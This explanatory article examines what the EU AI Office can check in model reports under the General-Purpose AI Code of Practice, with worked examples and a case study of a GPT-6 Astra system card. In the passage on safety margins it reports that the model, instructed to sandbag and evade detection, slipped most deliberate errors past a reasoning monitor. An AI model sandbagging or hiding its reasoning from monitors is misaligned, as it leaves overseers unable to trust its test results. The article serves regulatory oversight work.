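# What the EU AI Office can verify from model reports under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

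## The Code of Practice, the model report and the AI Office

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that offer AI models in the European Union. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025 as one way for those companies to show that they comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many different products. Developers of the most capable models who sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter promise to send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The company must explain in the report why it considers the model's large-scale risks acceptable and document the testing behind that view. Because the company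 is reporting on its own product, it matters how much of the report the AI Office can check for itself.

### Which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act places some duties on every provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the basic duties as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have additional, much heavier duties.

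Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) reprints the definition before its own list of risks. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the string of businesses that build on a model and pass it on.

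Under that definition, the category changes whenever the most advanced models do, which would make it awkward to administer, so lawmakers added a numerical threshold. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes two ways a model can enter the category. It can have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of elementary arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate it, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the category in mid-2025.

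The experts who wrote the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk rules, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, in *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Their suggestions to the Commission included a new threshold, a quick way for providers to contest the presumption, and thresholds based on something other than computing power. The number of models also affects checking, because a small team could closely read reports from a dozen companies but could hardly do the same for hundreds of models.

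### Article 55 and the gap the Code fills

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level and their sources. They must also track and report serious incidents, and ensure cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

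CSET reasonably found it unclear what the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks means in practice. Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough, how hard testers should push the model, or what level of risk is too high.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025). Nine of them, including the chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, spent nine months on the Safety and Security chapter, revising it over several rounds of comments from providers, civil society and other experts. They turned Article 55 into ten commitments, most of which inform a single decision. Before release, the provider must judge whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria it has chosen and written down beforehand, and it may proceed only if they are. CSET nonetheless thought the chapter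 went far beyond what the industry was doing at the time.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that the Commission had confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool. Providers' duties started the next day. For the first year, the AI Office could receive documents and talk to providers but had no enforcement powers. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By early November, the largest companies had answered the AI Office's first requests for information and it was analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line,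 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Who has signed, and what signing gains

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers are not on the list either.

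The list of signatories used to be longer. Euronews counted some 26 initial signatories in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Signatories may withdraw at any time, but a merger or a correction could also have shortened the list. The AI Office doesn't necessarily have a Model Report from every signatory, since the European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

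Signing the Code mainly gives a company narrower supervision. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises that, for companies that adhere to the Code, enforcement will focus on monitoring their adherence. Companies that don't sign must report what they do instead, and the Commission expects them to explain how it meets the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's. Meta, which did not sign, may therefore also end up measuring itself against the Code. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Bertuzzi also listed smaller fines among the expected benefits of signing.

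The European Commission also promised not to automatically treat it as a breach if a company did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing. It would instead assume good faith and work with the company.

Adherence to the Code does not give providers a presumption of conformity with the Act, though commentators often say it does. CSET, for example, explained the phrase as regulators assuming that adherence demonstrates compliance. *Article 55*(2) attaches the presumption to European harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and only as far as those standards cover the duties in question. Providers can rely on the Code until such standards arrive. Samwald and colleagues state in the first of the Code's specific objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A presumption would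 leave the AI Office to prove that something was wrong. Without one, a signatory's complete Model Report is evidence of compliance, and the AI Office remains free to investigate further.

### What a Model Report contains

A Model Report is hard to understand without the provider's Safety and Security Framework, which it applies to a particular model. In the Framework, which covers the whole company, the provider defines its risk tiers, the levels of capability or risk it will use to decide what is acceptable, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The provider must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

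Providers must look for systemic risks of any kind, but four are compulsory. Samwald and colleagues call them the specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps to bring about attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making it much easier for a malicious person to get started.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
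- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

The provider must set measurable tiers for these four systemic risks, but it may use other criteria for any other systemic risk if tiers are unsuitable.

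Commitment 7 of the Code governs the Model Report itself, in seven Measures:

- Measure 7.1 covers the model: its architecture, training, capabilities, versions and expected uses, plus a specification of how the provider wants it to behave, down to the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything).
- Measure 7.2 covers the reasons for going ahead, above all the justification for calling the risks acceptable.
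- Measure 7.3 covers the work underneath, from the identification of risks through the evaluation results, with sample outputs, to the safeguards and a sketch of the next six months of development.
- Measure 7.4 covers outside opinion: available reports from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having used no external evaluator.
- Measure 7.5 covers changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes computing much more efficient, or a model whose written-out reasoning has become harder for humans to read.
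- Measure 7.6 sets out when the provider must update the report.
- Measure 7.7 sets out how and when the report reaches the AI Office.

Small and medium-sized companies may include less detail in their model reports. A provider may also write a single report for several models when its risk work on one cannot be understood without the others.

### The timetable

The provider must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The provider may redact only what national security laws require. The chapter has no approval step, so the AI Office may well start reading the report on the day the model is released.

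If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may also submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must send an interim report without delay, but that report need only contain the justification (Measure 7.2) and the changes to the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). Evaluation results, sample outputs and outside testers' reports can all come later. Until they arrive, the AI Office could have very little evidence to test the justification against, while people are already using the model.

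The deadline for updating a model report depends on what prompts the update. A provider has to revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident, access to new tools or a better method of testing. It should finish the revision within "a reasonable amount of time" and then has five business days to deliver it. The five days start when the update is "confirmed", which the Code's glossary defines as having passed the company's own approval procedure, so the company has some influence over the delivery deadline. The rule is stricter when the provider deliberately changes the model. It must then finish the risk assessment and the update before the changed model goes on the market, although the 15-day grace period for delivery is also available for updates.

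A provider must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update for a model that has not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for each identified risk.

That last exemption, which recurs throughout the chapter, applies to a model if the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm than for a "safe reference model", if it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and if no known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. The reference model has normally been through the full process and has a Model Report. But a model that went on the market before the Code was published can also be the reference model, if the provider knows enough about it and has no other reason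 to think its risks unacceptable. In that case, the AI Office may never have received a Model Report for the reference model.

### Model Report, public summary and system card

The Model Report is easily confused with two documents that the public can see. The first is the summary under Measure 10.2, a shortened version of the Model Report with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Before publishing it, signatories remove whatever would weaken those safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and need not publish one for a similarly safe or safer model. CSET regretted how little scrutiny that allows.

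A system card is the public document on a model's tests and safeguards that a developer issues at release. No Measure in the chapter requires one or fixes its contents. A provider could presumably use its system card as the summary, since Measure 10.2 leaves the form open, but the card would still be written for the public and leave out whatever its publisher thought wise to omit. The same is true of other accounts that companies volunteer. For example, two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety and transparency work matches the Code.

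The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, which must treat it under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act. A provider could choose to publish the full report, since Measure 7.7 mentions a publicly accessible link as one way to deliver it, but it doesn't have to. Outsiders cannot read the full reports, so public analysis relies on the text of the Code, which shows what a report has to contain, and on system cards, which show what the same companies were willing to publish. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took this approach before the Code was final, comparing its third draft with the commitments and practices that leading companies had adopted voluntarily. The method is limited because a Model Report may contain information that the system card omits, and only the provider and the AI Office can tell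 whether it does.

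## What it means to verify a model report

"Verifying" a Model Report can mean several different things. An AI Office official with the full report can compare its contents with the Code, or request the log files behind a number and recalculate it. Someone can also rerun a test, question whether the test was sensible, look for holes in the argument, or disagree with the company about how much risk is acceptable. A report can pass one of these checks and fail another.

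In an invented example, a provider tests its new model on 40 cyber-attack tasks, and the model solves 12 of them, or 30%. In the provider's Framework, the risk tier for cyber offence begins at 50%. The provider concludes in its Model Report that the risk is acceptable, with a margin of 20 percentage points. An official could ask six questions about that conclusion and would need different material to answer each one.

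| Question | What the checker wants to know | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the report contain everything the Code requires? | The report and the Code; for hidden omissions, the provider's records or other documents |
| Accuracy | Do the reported figures match the provider's records? | The records: transcripts, scores and logs |
| Reproducibility | Would a rerun give the same result? | The model, the tasks, the code and the settings |
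| Validity | Does the test measure the risk that the provider says it measures? | The tasks and transcripts, expertise in the risk, and often the model |
| Inference | Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? | Mostly the report alone |
| Acceptability | Is the accepted level of risk the right one? | A standard from outside the report |

### Completeness and accuracy

A Model Report is complete if it contains everything that Commitment 7 requires, and an official can check part of that by reading the report. For each relevant evaluation, Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation (the work done to bring out the model's full ability). The provider must also compare the scores with human baselines where those apply, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. If the invented provider had written only "12 of 40", the official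 would see within minutes that the entry was incomplete.

Omissions are harder to find. The same Measure requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", but a reader can't tell from the report that a result is missing. The hypothetical provider might have run a second set of tasks, on which the model did much better, and decided that the results weren't relevant. An official would learn of them only from the provider's records or from evidence elsewhere.

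In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) describes how officials could look for signs of omissions in one part of the Model Report, the specification of how the provider wants the model to behave. Officials could compare the specification with the provider's advertising, its Framework and the evaluations in the report itself. For example, if a company advertises that its model can carry out tasks autonomously, it presumably has intentions about autonomy that belong in the specification. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models once did not cover autonomy, which is relevant to the risk of losing control of a model. Where officials suspect an omission, Chan recommends asking the provider whether it was deliberate.

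Chan also reads the Code as requiring providers to document only those conflicts between principles that could significantly affect systemic risk. OpenAI's specification contains more than 30 principles, and a provider could hardly document every possible conflict between them. Chan's reading seems sensible, but it means that an official must decide which conflicts are significant before deciding that any are missing from a report.

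Accuracy is narrower and means that the figures in the report match the provider's records. In the example, the checker would count the successes in the transcripts and the scoring output. The checker would also check whether the provider started with 40 tasks or started with 46 and dropped six after technical failures, and whether the version in the logs is the one now on the market. Nobody can establish accuracy from the report alone, because a mistyped figure looks just like a correct one. Five sample transcripts might expose a gross misdescription, but they can't confirm a total.

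Outsiders occasionally have evidence about a report's accuracy too. Chan suggests comparing the system prompts in a Model Report with those that third parties have extracted from the products and published. If the two sets are largely inconsistent, the provider may not be using the prompts it submitted.

A figure can match the records and still be wrong if the records contain errors. For example, if the scoring program marked a successful attack as a failure, a provider that copied the score accurately would report a wrong result. Such an error is a flaw in the test's validity.

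### Reproducibility and validity

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Samwald and colleagues define reproducibility as the "ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results" when the input data, computational techniques, code and conditions stay the same, so that other researchers can validate, reproduce or improve on the results.

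"Consistent" can't mean identical, because models usually generate their answers partly at random. A second run of the 40 tasks might produce 11 or 14 successes without anyone having made a mistake. The glossary doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that predates the Code, defines reproducibility in nearly the same way. It cites an experiment in which results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were noisy across ten runs with the same questions and prompting method.

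To rerun a test, a checker needs the exact version of the model, the tasks, the code and the settings. The glossary's examples of how a provider may show reproducibility include successful peer review and giving the AI Office evaluation data and code through a secure release. Because the examples are joined by "and/or", a provider could claim reproducibility without giving the AI Office anything it could run.

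Outsiders are less able to verify a model report. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, cites the April 2026 release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example of the most cooperative disclosure available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations, but key sections of the risk assessment were redacted and third parties could not reproduce the safety claims. The AI Office should be spared most of the redactions, but reading about a test would not by itself enable it to run the test.

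A test is valid if it measures the risk that the provider says it measures. The Code's glossary defines two kinds of validity. A test has internal validity if its results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. It has external validity if it is calibrated well enough for its results to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".

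For the invented provider, internal validity depends largely on what caused the 28 failures, some of which may have come from a broken tool or a time limit that was too short. Some of the 12 successes may also be suspect, if those tasks had appeared in the model's training data. The glossary suggests ways to show that such problems are absent, including larger samples, repeated runs under different conditions and detailed inspection of transcripts. External validity depends on how closely the 40 tasks resemble the large-scale attacks the Code is concerned with. If the tasks came from student hacking competitions, the 30% score might accurately measure the model's performance in those competitions but be a poor guide to its ability to carry out large-scale attacks.

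Paskov and colleagues treat this last problem, whether the experiment suits the claim, as a part of external validity called construct validity. The term is helpful, though the Code's glossary doesn't use it. Their example is Meta's Llama 3. Meta tested how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content, but didn't account for the fact that anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards through fine-tuning, a round of additional training. The result described the model as Meta released it, not the altered version a malicious user could use. Appendix 3.2 of the Code now addresses this by requiring providers to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

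Some choices about validity have no purely technical answer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from the system card of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted the model's refusals in a capability test as successes, reasoning that a model that refuses might well be able to do the task. It thus preferred to overstate the model's ability rather than miss it. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes it from a technical one. Under the same rule, any refusals among the invented provider's 28 failures would push its score above 30%, so a checker has to know whether the provider counted refusals as successes.

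The AI Office also cannot easily judge a test by comparing it with a competitor's. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

### Inference and acceptability

To check the inference, an official takes the evidence and the provider's own criteria as given and works out whether the conclusion follows. The invented provider's model scored 30%, and the tier begins at 50%. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, the provider has to assume that a model scoring below 50% on these tasks could not do unacceptable harm in the world, and that the 20-point margin covers whatever the test missed.

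The invented provider has not yet given a reason for the second assumption. Under Measure 4.1, the safety margin must be appropriate to the risk and account for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation and users getting around safeguards. The provider has only subtracted 30 from 50 to get the distance between the score and the tier, and would still have to explain why that distance is large enough. The same Measure requires a judgement on the overall systemic risk, and whether the model might help someone make a biological weapon can't be judged from a cyber score.

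An official can find gaps like these using only the report and the Framework, but filling them may require much more. For example, if the provider adds that its elicitation was thorough, the official returns to checking validity.

Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as that a model is safe enough. They consider the normative claims the most consequential and the hardest to reproduce. When a developer reports that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons above its threshold, Vishwarupe and colleagues would want the test protocol, the scope of the test set, and the threshold with its rationale. They write that developers almost never publish the protocol or the rationale. That complaint is about public documents, and a Model Report should contain more. For research papers, they propose that authors who can't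 show their evidence to anyone, even in confidence, may not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold. This rule would also suit a regulator.

Acceptability is whether the provider has accepted the right amount of risk. People can agree that the model solves 30% of the tasks and that the provider applied its tier correctly, and someone can still think the tier should begin at 25%. No transcript would settle that disagreement, which is partly about how much harm people should accept in return for a useful model. The checker needs a standard, which the Code doesn't supply because it lets providers define the tiers.

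Martino Lena points out that more experts wouldn't solve this, because they would still be grading against standards that the providers set. OpenAI reported in the Astra system card that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as its developer intends. Whether that was a good decision depends on how far alignment can be relied on as a safeguard, and on who gets to decide. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the steps at which providers make such judgements, and that providers record their choices against it. Officials could then find the choices more easily and see which companies were outliers, but they would still need their own grounds for calling a choice wrong.

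### Passing one check and failing another

A good answer to one of the six questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to any other. Suppose the invented provider's report is complete, with every section filled in and the samples attached, but an employee has swapped two digits in the number of tasks solved. The model actually solved 21 tasks, which is more than half, so it has reached the tier.

Now suppose the figure is right. The logs show 12 successes, and an outside laboratory gets the same number when it reruns the test. But the provider stopped every attempt after ten minutes, while a real attacker could leave the model running for days. The result is accurate and reproducible, but it doesn't measure what that attacker could do. Rerunning the test doesn't fix this, because the laboratory uses the same time limit.

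A valid result can also support a bad decision. Suppose the tasks are realistic, the time limit is generous and 30% is a fair estimate of what the model can do, but the 12 tasks it solved include all three that involve taking control of a power grid. The provider follows its own rule correctly, since 30% is below 50%, but the rule gives a grid attack the same weight as any other task.

The order of the checks still matters in practice. Examining an inference from 12 successes is of little use if the real number was 21, and an official with limited time might reasonably start with the figures the conclusion depends on most.

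### Compliance and safety

The AI Office's legal task is to check compliance. Samwald and colleagues list enabling the AI Office "to assess compliance" among the Code's objectives. The formal requests for information that the AI Office first sent on 29 August 2026 serve to verify compliance with the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Whether a model is safe, by contrast, depends on what will happen once people use it.

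A company could comply with the Code and still release a dangerous model. It could define its tiers, run the best tests available, hire outside evaluators and justify its decision at length, but the tests could miss something. According to the Code's recitals, finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". A company with a harmless model could also breach the Code by delivering its report late.

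The Code's requirements go beyond procedure. Providers must justify how their criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable, and the recitals require everyone to interpret the commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Code uses "appropriate" for both tiers and safety margins, and the glossary defines it as suitable and necessary to achieve that aim. An official could therefore argue that a tier that lets a dangerous model through was never appropriate, and that the provider had failed to adhere to the Code.

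That argument might be the only one left in the invented provider's case. The AI Office could find that the report contained every required item, that every figure was correct and that the tests were sound, and still think that 50% was too high. To challenge it under the Code, officials would have to show that a model below 50% can do serious harm, which would require evidence about the model and the world that the provider had no duty to include in its report.

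## The justification that the risk is acceptable

The invented provider whose model solved 12 of 40 cyber-attack tasks justified its release by subtracting 30 from 50. A real signatory has to write more than that. Under Measure 7.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a Model Report must contain:

- a detailed justification for calling the model's systemic risks acceptable, including details of the safety margins;
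- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether governments or other outsiders had a say, and whether and how independent external evaluators influenced the decision.

If one of the failure conditions comes true, the provider has grounds to update the Model Report under Measure 7.6. The provider writes these conditions itself, so it can make them easier or harder to meet. "Outside testers get the model to solve more than half of these tasks" would be a useful condition, but "The threat landscape changes significantly" would not, because nobody could say when it had happened. An official can tell useful conditions from vague ones as soon as the report arrives, without extra data.

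The description of the decision mostly recounts meetings, so an official can check it only against the company's records. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show it to the AI Office on request.

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 govern how the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the provider writes its criteria into its Framework. Its risk tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, though they may also cover other things, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must also explain why using the tiers as proposed ensures that the risks are acceptable, individually and together.

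Measure 4.2 requires a provider to find a model's risks acceptable before going ahead with developing it, using it internally or selling it. If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the provider must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and if necessary restrict the model or take it off the market. Every Model Report for a new model should therefore argue that the risks are acceptable, because a provider that found them unacceptable would have had to hold the model back.

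### The argument, premise by premise

Providers' actual justifications are confidential, but the Code leaves room for only a few kinds of argument. A typical one would go like this:

1. The provider has identified all the systemic risks that the model poses.
2. For each risk, either the model is below the tier that calls for more safeguards, or it is above that tier and the safeguards hold.
3. The safety margin covers errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and failures of the safeguards.
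4. A model that meets these conditions poses an acceptable risk.

Therefore, the risk is acceptable. The conclusion does follow if all four statements are true, so the official has to examine the statements.

Nobody can prove that a list of risks is complete, but an official can check much of it from the report alone. The official can first check that the four compulsory risks are there. For other risks, the provider must describe how it searched, and the official can compare that search with the Code's first appendix, which lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk, such as evading human oversight and automating AI research. If a model has one of those capabilities and the report includes no related risk, the official can ask why. To find out whether the provider knew about a risk and left it out, the official would need the provider's incident logs and internal test results.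 Whether a risk that the provider considered and dropped was big enough to count as systemic is a matter of judgement.

The AI Office can also influence the list, because Measure 2.1 requires providers to take into account relevant information that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel sends them or publishes. If officials think a provider has missed a risk, they can send it the evidence, and the provider would then find it hard to justify ignoring the risk in its next report.

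An official can check in seconds whether a score is below a tier, but checking whether the score is right is much harder and depends on the evaluation data. When the model is above the tier, the argument depends on the safeguards. The provider has to describe each safeguard and its limitations, and compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. That comparison shows how much of the argument depends on the safeguards. The Code also requires more thorough testing of a safeguard the more the decision relies on it. An official can therefore see a flaw in the report if the provider relies heavily on one filter but tested it lightly, though finding out whether the filter works requires someone to attack it.

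Even when test results are good, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is less worried about single answers getting past one layer of defence because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That is plausible, but OpenAI calls it a hypothesis. An official could see from the system card that the decision to accept the risk depends on this hypothesis, but would need biosecurity experts to assess whether it is true. Even if it is, someone has to decide whether failing to refuse about one in six of these requests is acceptable.

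The safety margin is the easiest part of the justification for a provider to say very little about. From the report alone, an official can check whether the provider justifies the size of the margin and whether that justification covers each kind of uncertainty in Measure 4.1. One of the Code's examples is the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and the AI Office can collect its own evidence on this. Each provider must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. After a few years, officials could compare these estimates with what happened and see whether the provider's forecasts tend to be wrong.

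Other errors are much harder to quantify, such as those from sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. These results don't show that Astra sandbags without instructions, but they suggest that on a test like this one, a margin of less than 16 percentage points wouldn't cover sandbagging alone. It is again a judgement how likely such an error has to be before the margin must cover it.

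### How definite the tiers are

In OpenAI's risk framework, the Preparedness Framework, the levels that matter for release are High and Critical. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for AI self-improvement.

In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It rates a model Critical if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. These definitions are qualitative, so OpenAI uses tests with "indicative thresholds" to decide whether a model meets them.

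| Test | Level | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | High | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Predicting how well altered virus shells package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | n/a |
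| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | n/a |
| Predicting which cells bat coronaviruses enter | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | n/a |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus evolves | Critical | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 | n/a |

For the Critical tests, the table gives the better result where OpenAI reports two versions of the model.

The thresholds for High come from human experts. Three are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the fourth is the experts' consensus answer. A reader could dispute that choice, but its basis is clear. The Critical thresholds have a much weaker basis. OpenAI writes that setting a threshold was difficult for three of the four tests and calls its approach preliminary. It based those thresholds largely on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change the methods and thresholds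 as it learns more.

The table also shows that Astra's result on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. Astra is well below the threshold if they count as failures and above it if they count as successes. With refusals as successes, Astra passed the threshold on three of the four High tests instead of two, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI doesn't say in that explanation how many tests a model has to pass, so an official couldn't work out Astra's tier from the scores alone.

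The cyber tier is vaguer. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". In OpenAI's own test, Astra developed a working exploit against a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of the lab's suites, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the cautious choice and classified Astra as Critical, but another company could have followed the same rule and concluded from the same evidence that its model fell just short.

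OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05% on fixing bugs in internal research experiments and that this was below its indicative threshold for High in AI self-improvement. The accompanying text gives no figure for the threshold.

An official comparing the card with the Code would also notice two possible mismatches. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and the card mentions no cyber level above Critical. If the Preparedness Framework has none, OpenAI would need to define another tier for the Code's purposes. The Code also requires tiers for harmful manipulation, which isn't one of the three categories in which OpenAI reports a level for Astra. OpenAI may have dealt with both in documents it sent to the AI Office. The AI Office can check both from documents, quickly and without technical expertise.

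### Challenging the provider's criteria

So far, the official has mostly been checking whether a provider followed its own rules. Under the Code, the provider sets its own limit on risk and decides how much margin below that limit is enough. Older safety regimes work differently. In nuclear safety, for example, the plant operator must stay within a limit set by someone else. The OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) describes the margin as adequate if a conservative prediction stays below the regulatory acceptance criterion, which is itself conservative enough to make the probability of failure negligible.

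The AI Office can still challenge a provider's threshold for acceptable risk, but it has to base the challenge on a few terms in the Code, mainly "measurable", "appropriate" and "state of the art".

The glossary doesn't define "measurable". It must mean more than "described in words", because Measure 3.4 lets providers express their risk estimates as labels such as "moderate", and Measure 4.1 sets an additional requirement for tiers. A sensible reading would be that two competent people with the same evidence should usually agree on whether a model has reached the tier. OpenAI's individual biology thresholds pass that test, but the step from four scores to a tier might not, and neither might "many hardened" systems. This is probably the easiest challenge for the AI Office to make, because officials only have to show that a tier's boundary can't be determined, not that it is in the wrong place.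 Its effect is limited, because a provider can answer it by choosing a number, even a bad one.

"Appropriate" applies to both the tiers and the margin. The recitals, which set out the principles behind the commitments, strengthen the argument that a tier that lets a dangerous model through was never appropriate. In them, Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A provider that uses a less advanced method therefore has a heavy burden of proof. The recitals also mention the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, but they apply it only to how providers identify risks, so it is weak support for moving a tier.

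The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate risks, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A company therefore can't defend an outdated method by pointing out that its competitors use it too. The Framework as a whole must be state-of-the-art, so its tiers presumably must be too, although Measure 4.1 requires only "appropriate" ones. Providers must also be able to show the AI Office, on request, why they chose a particular state-of-the-art method.

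The state of the art is mostly about methods. It can show that a provider should have used better elicitation or a better way of modelling an attack, but not how much extra risk of a biological attack is tolerable. For some tests, there may be no established way to set the threshold. Surveying 14 experts may be the state of the art in deciding how well a model should be allowed to predict which cells a coronavirus can enter.

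The AI Office can also compare several companies' Frameworks. If one company's tier allows much more than the others', the Office has reason to ask why. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code coherently. The taskforce would be a natural place to raise such differences, though providers' tests often differ too much for a direct comparison.

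### Releasing a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor

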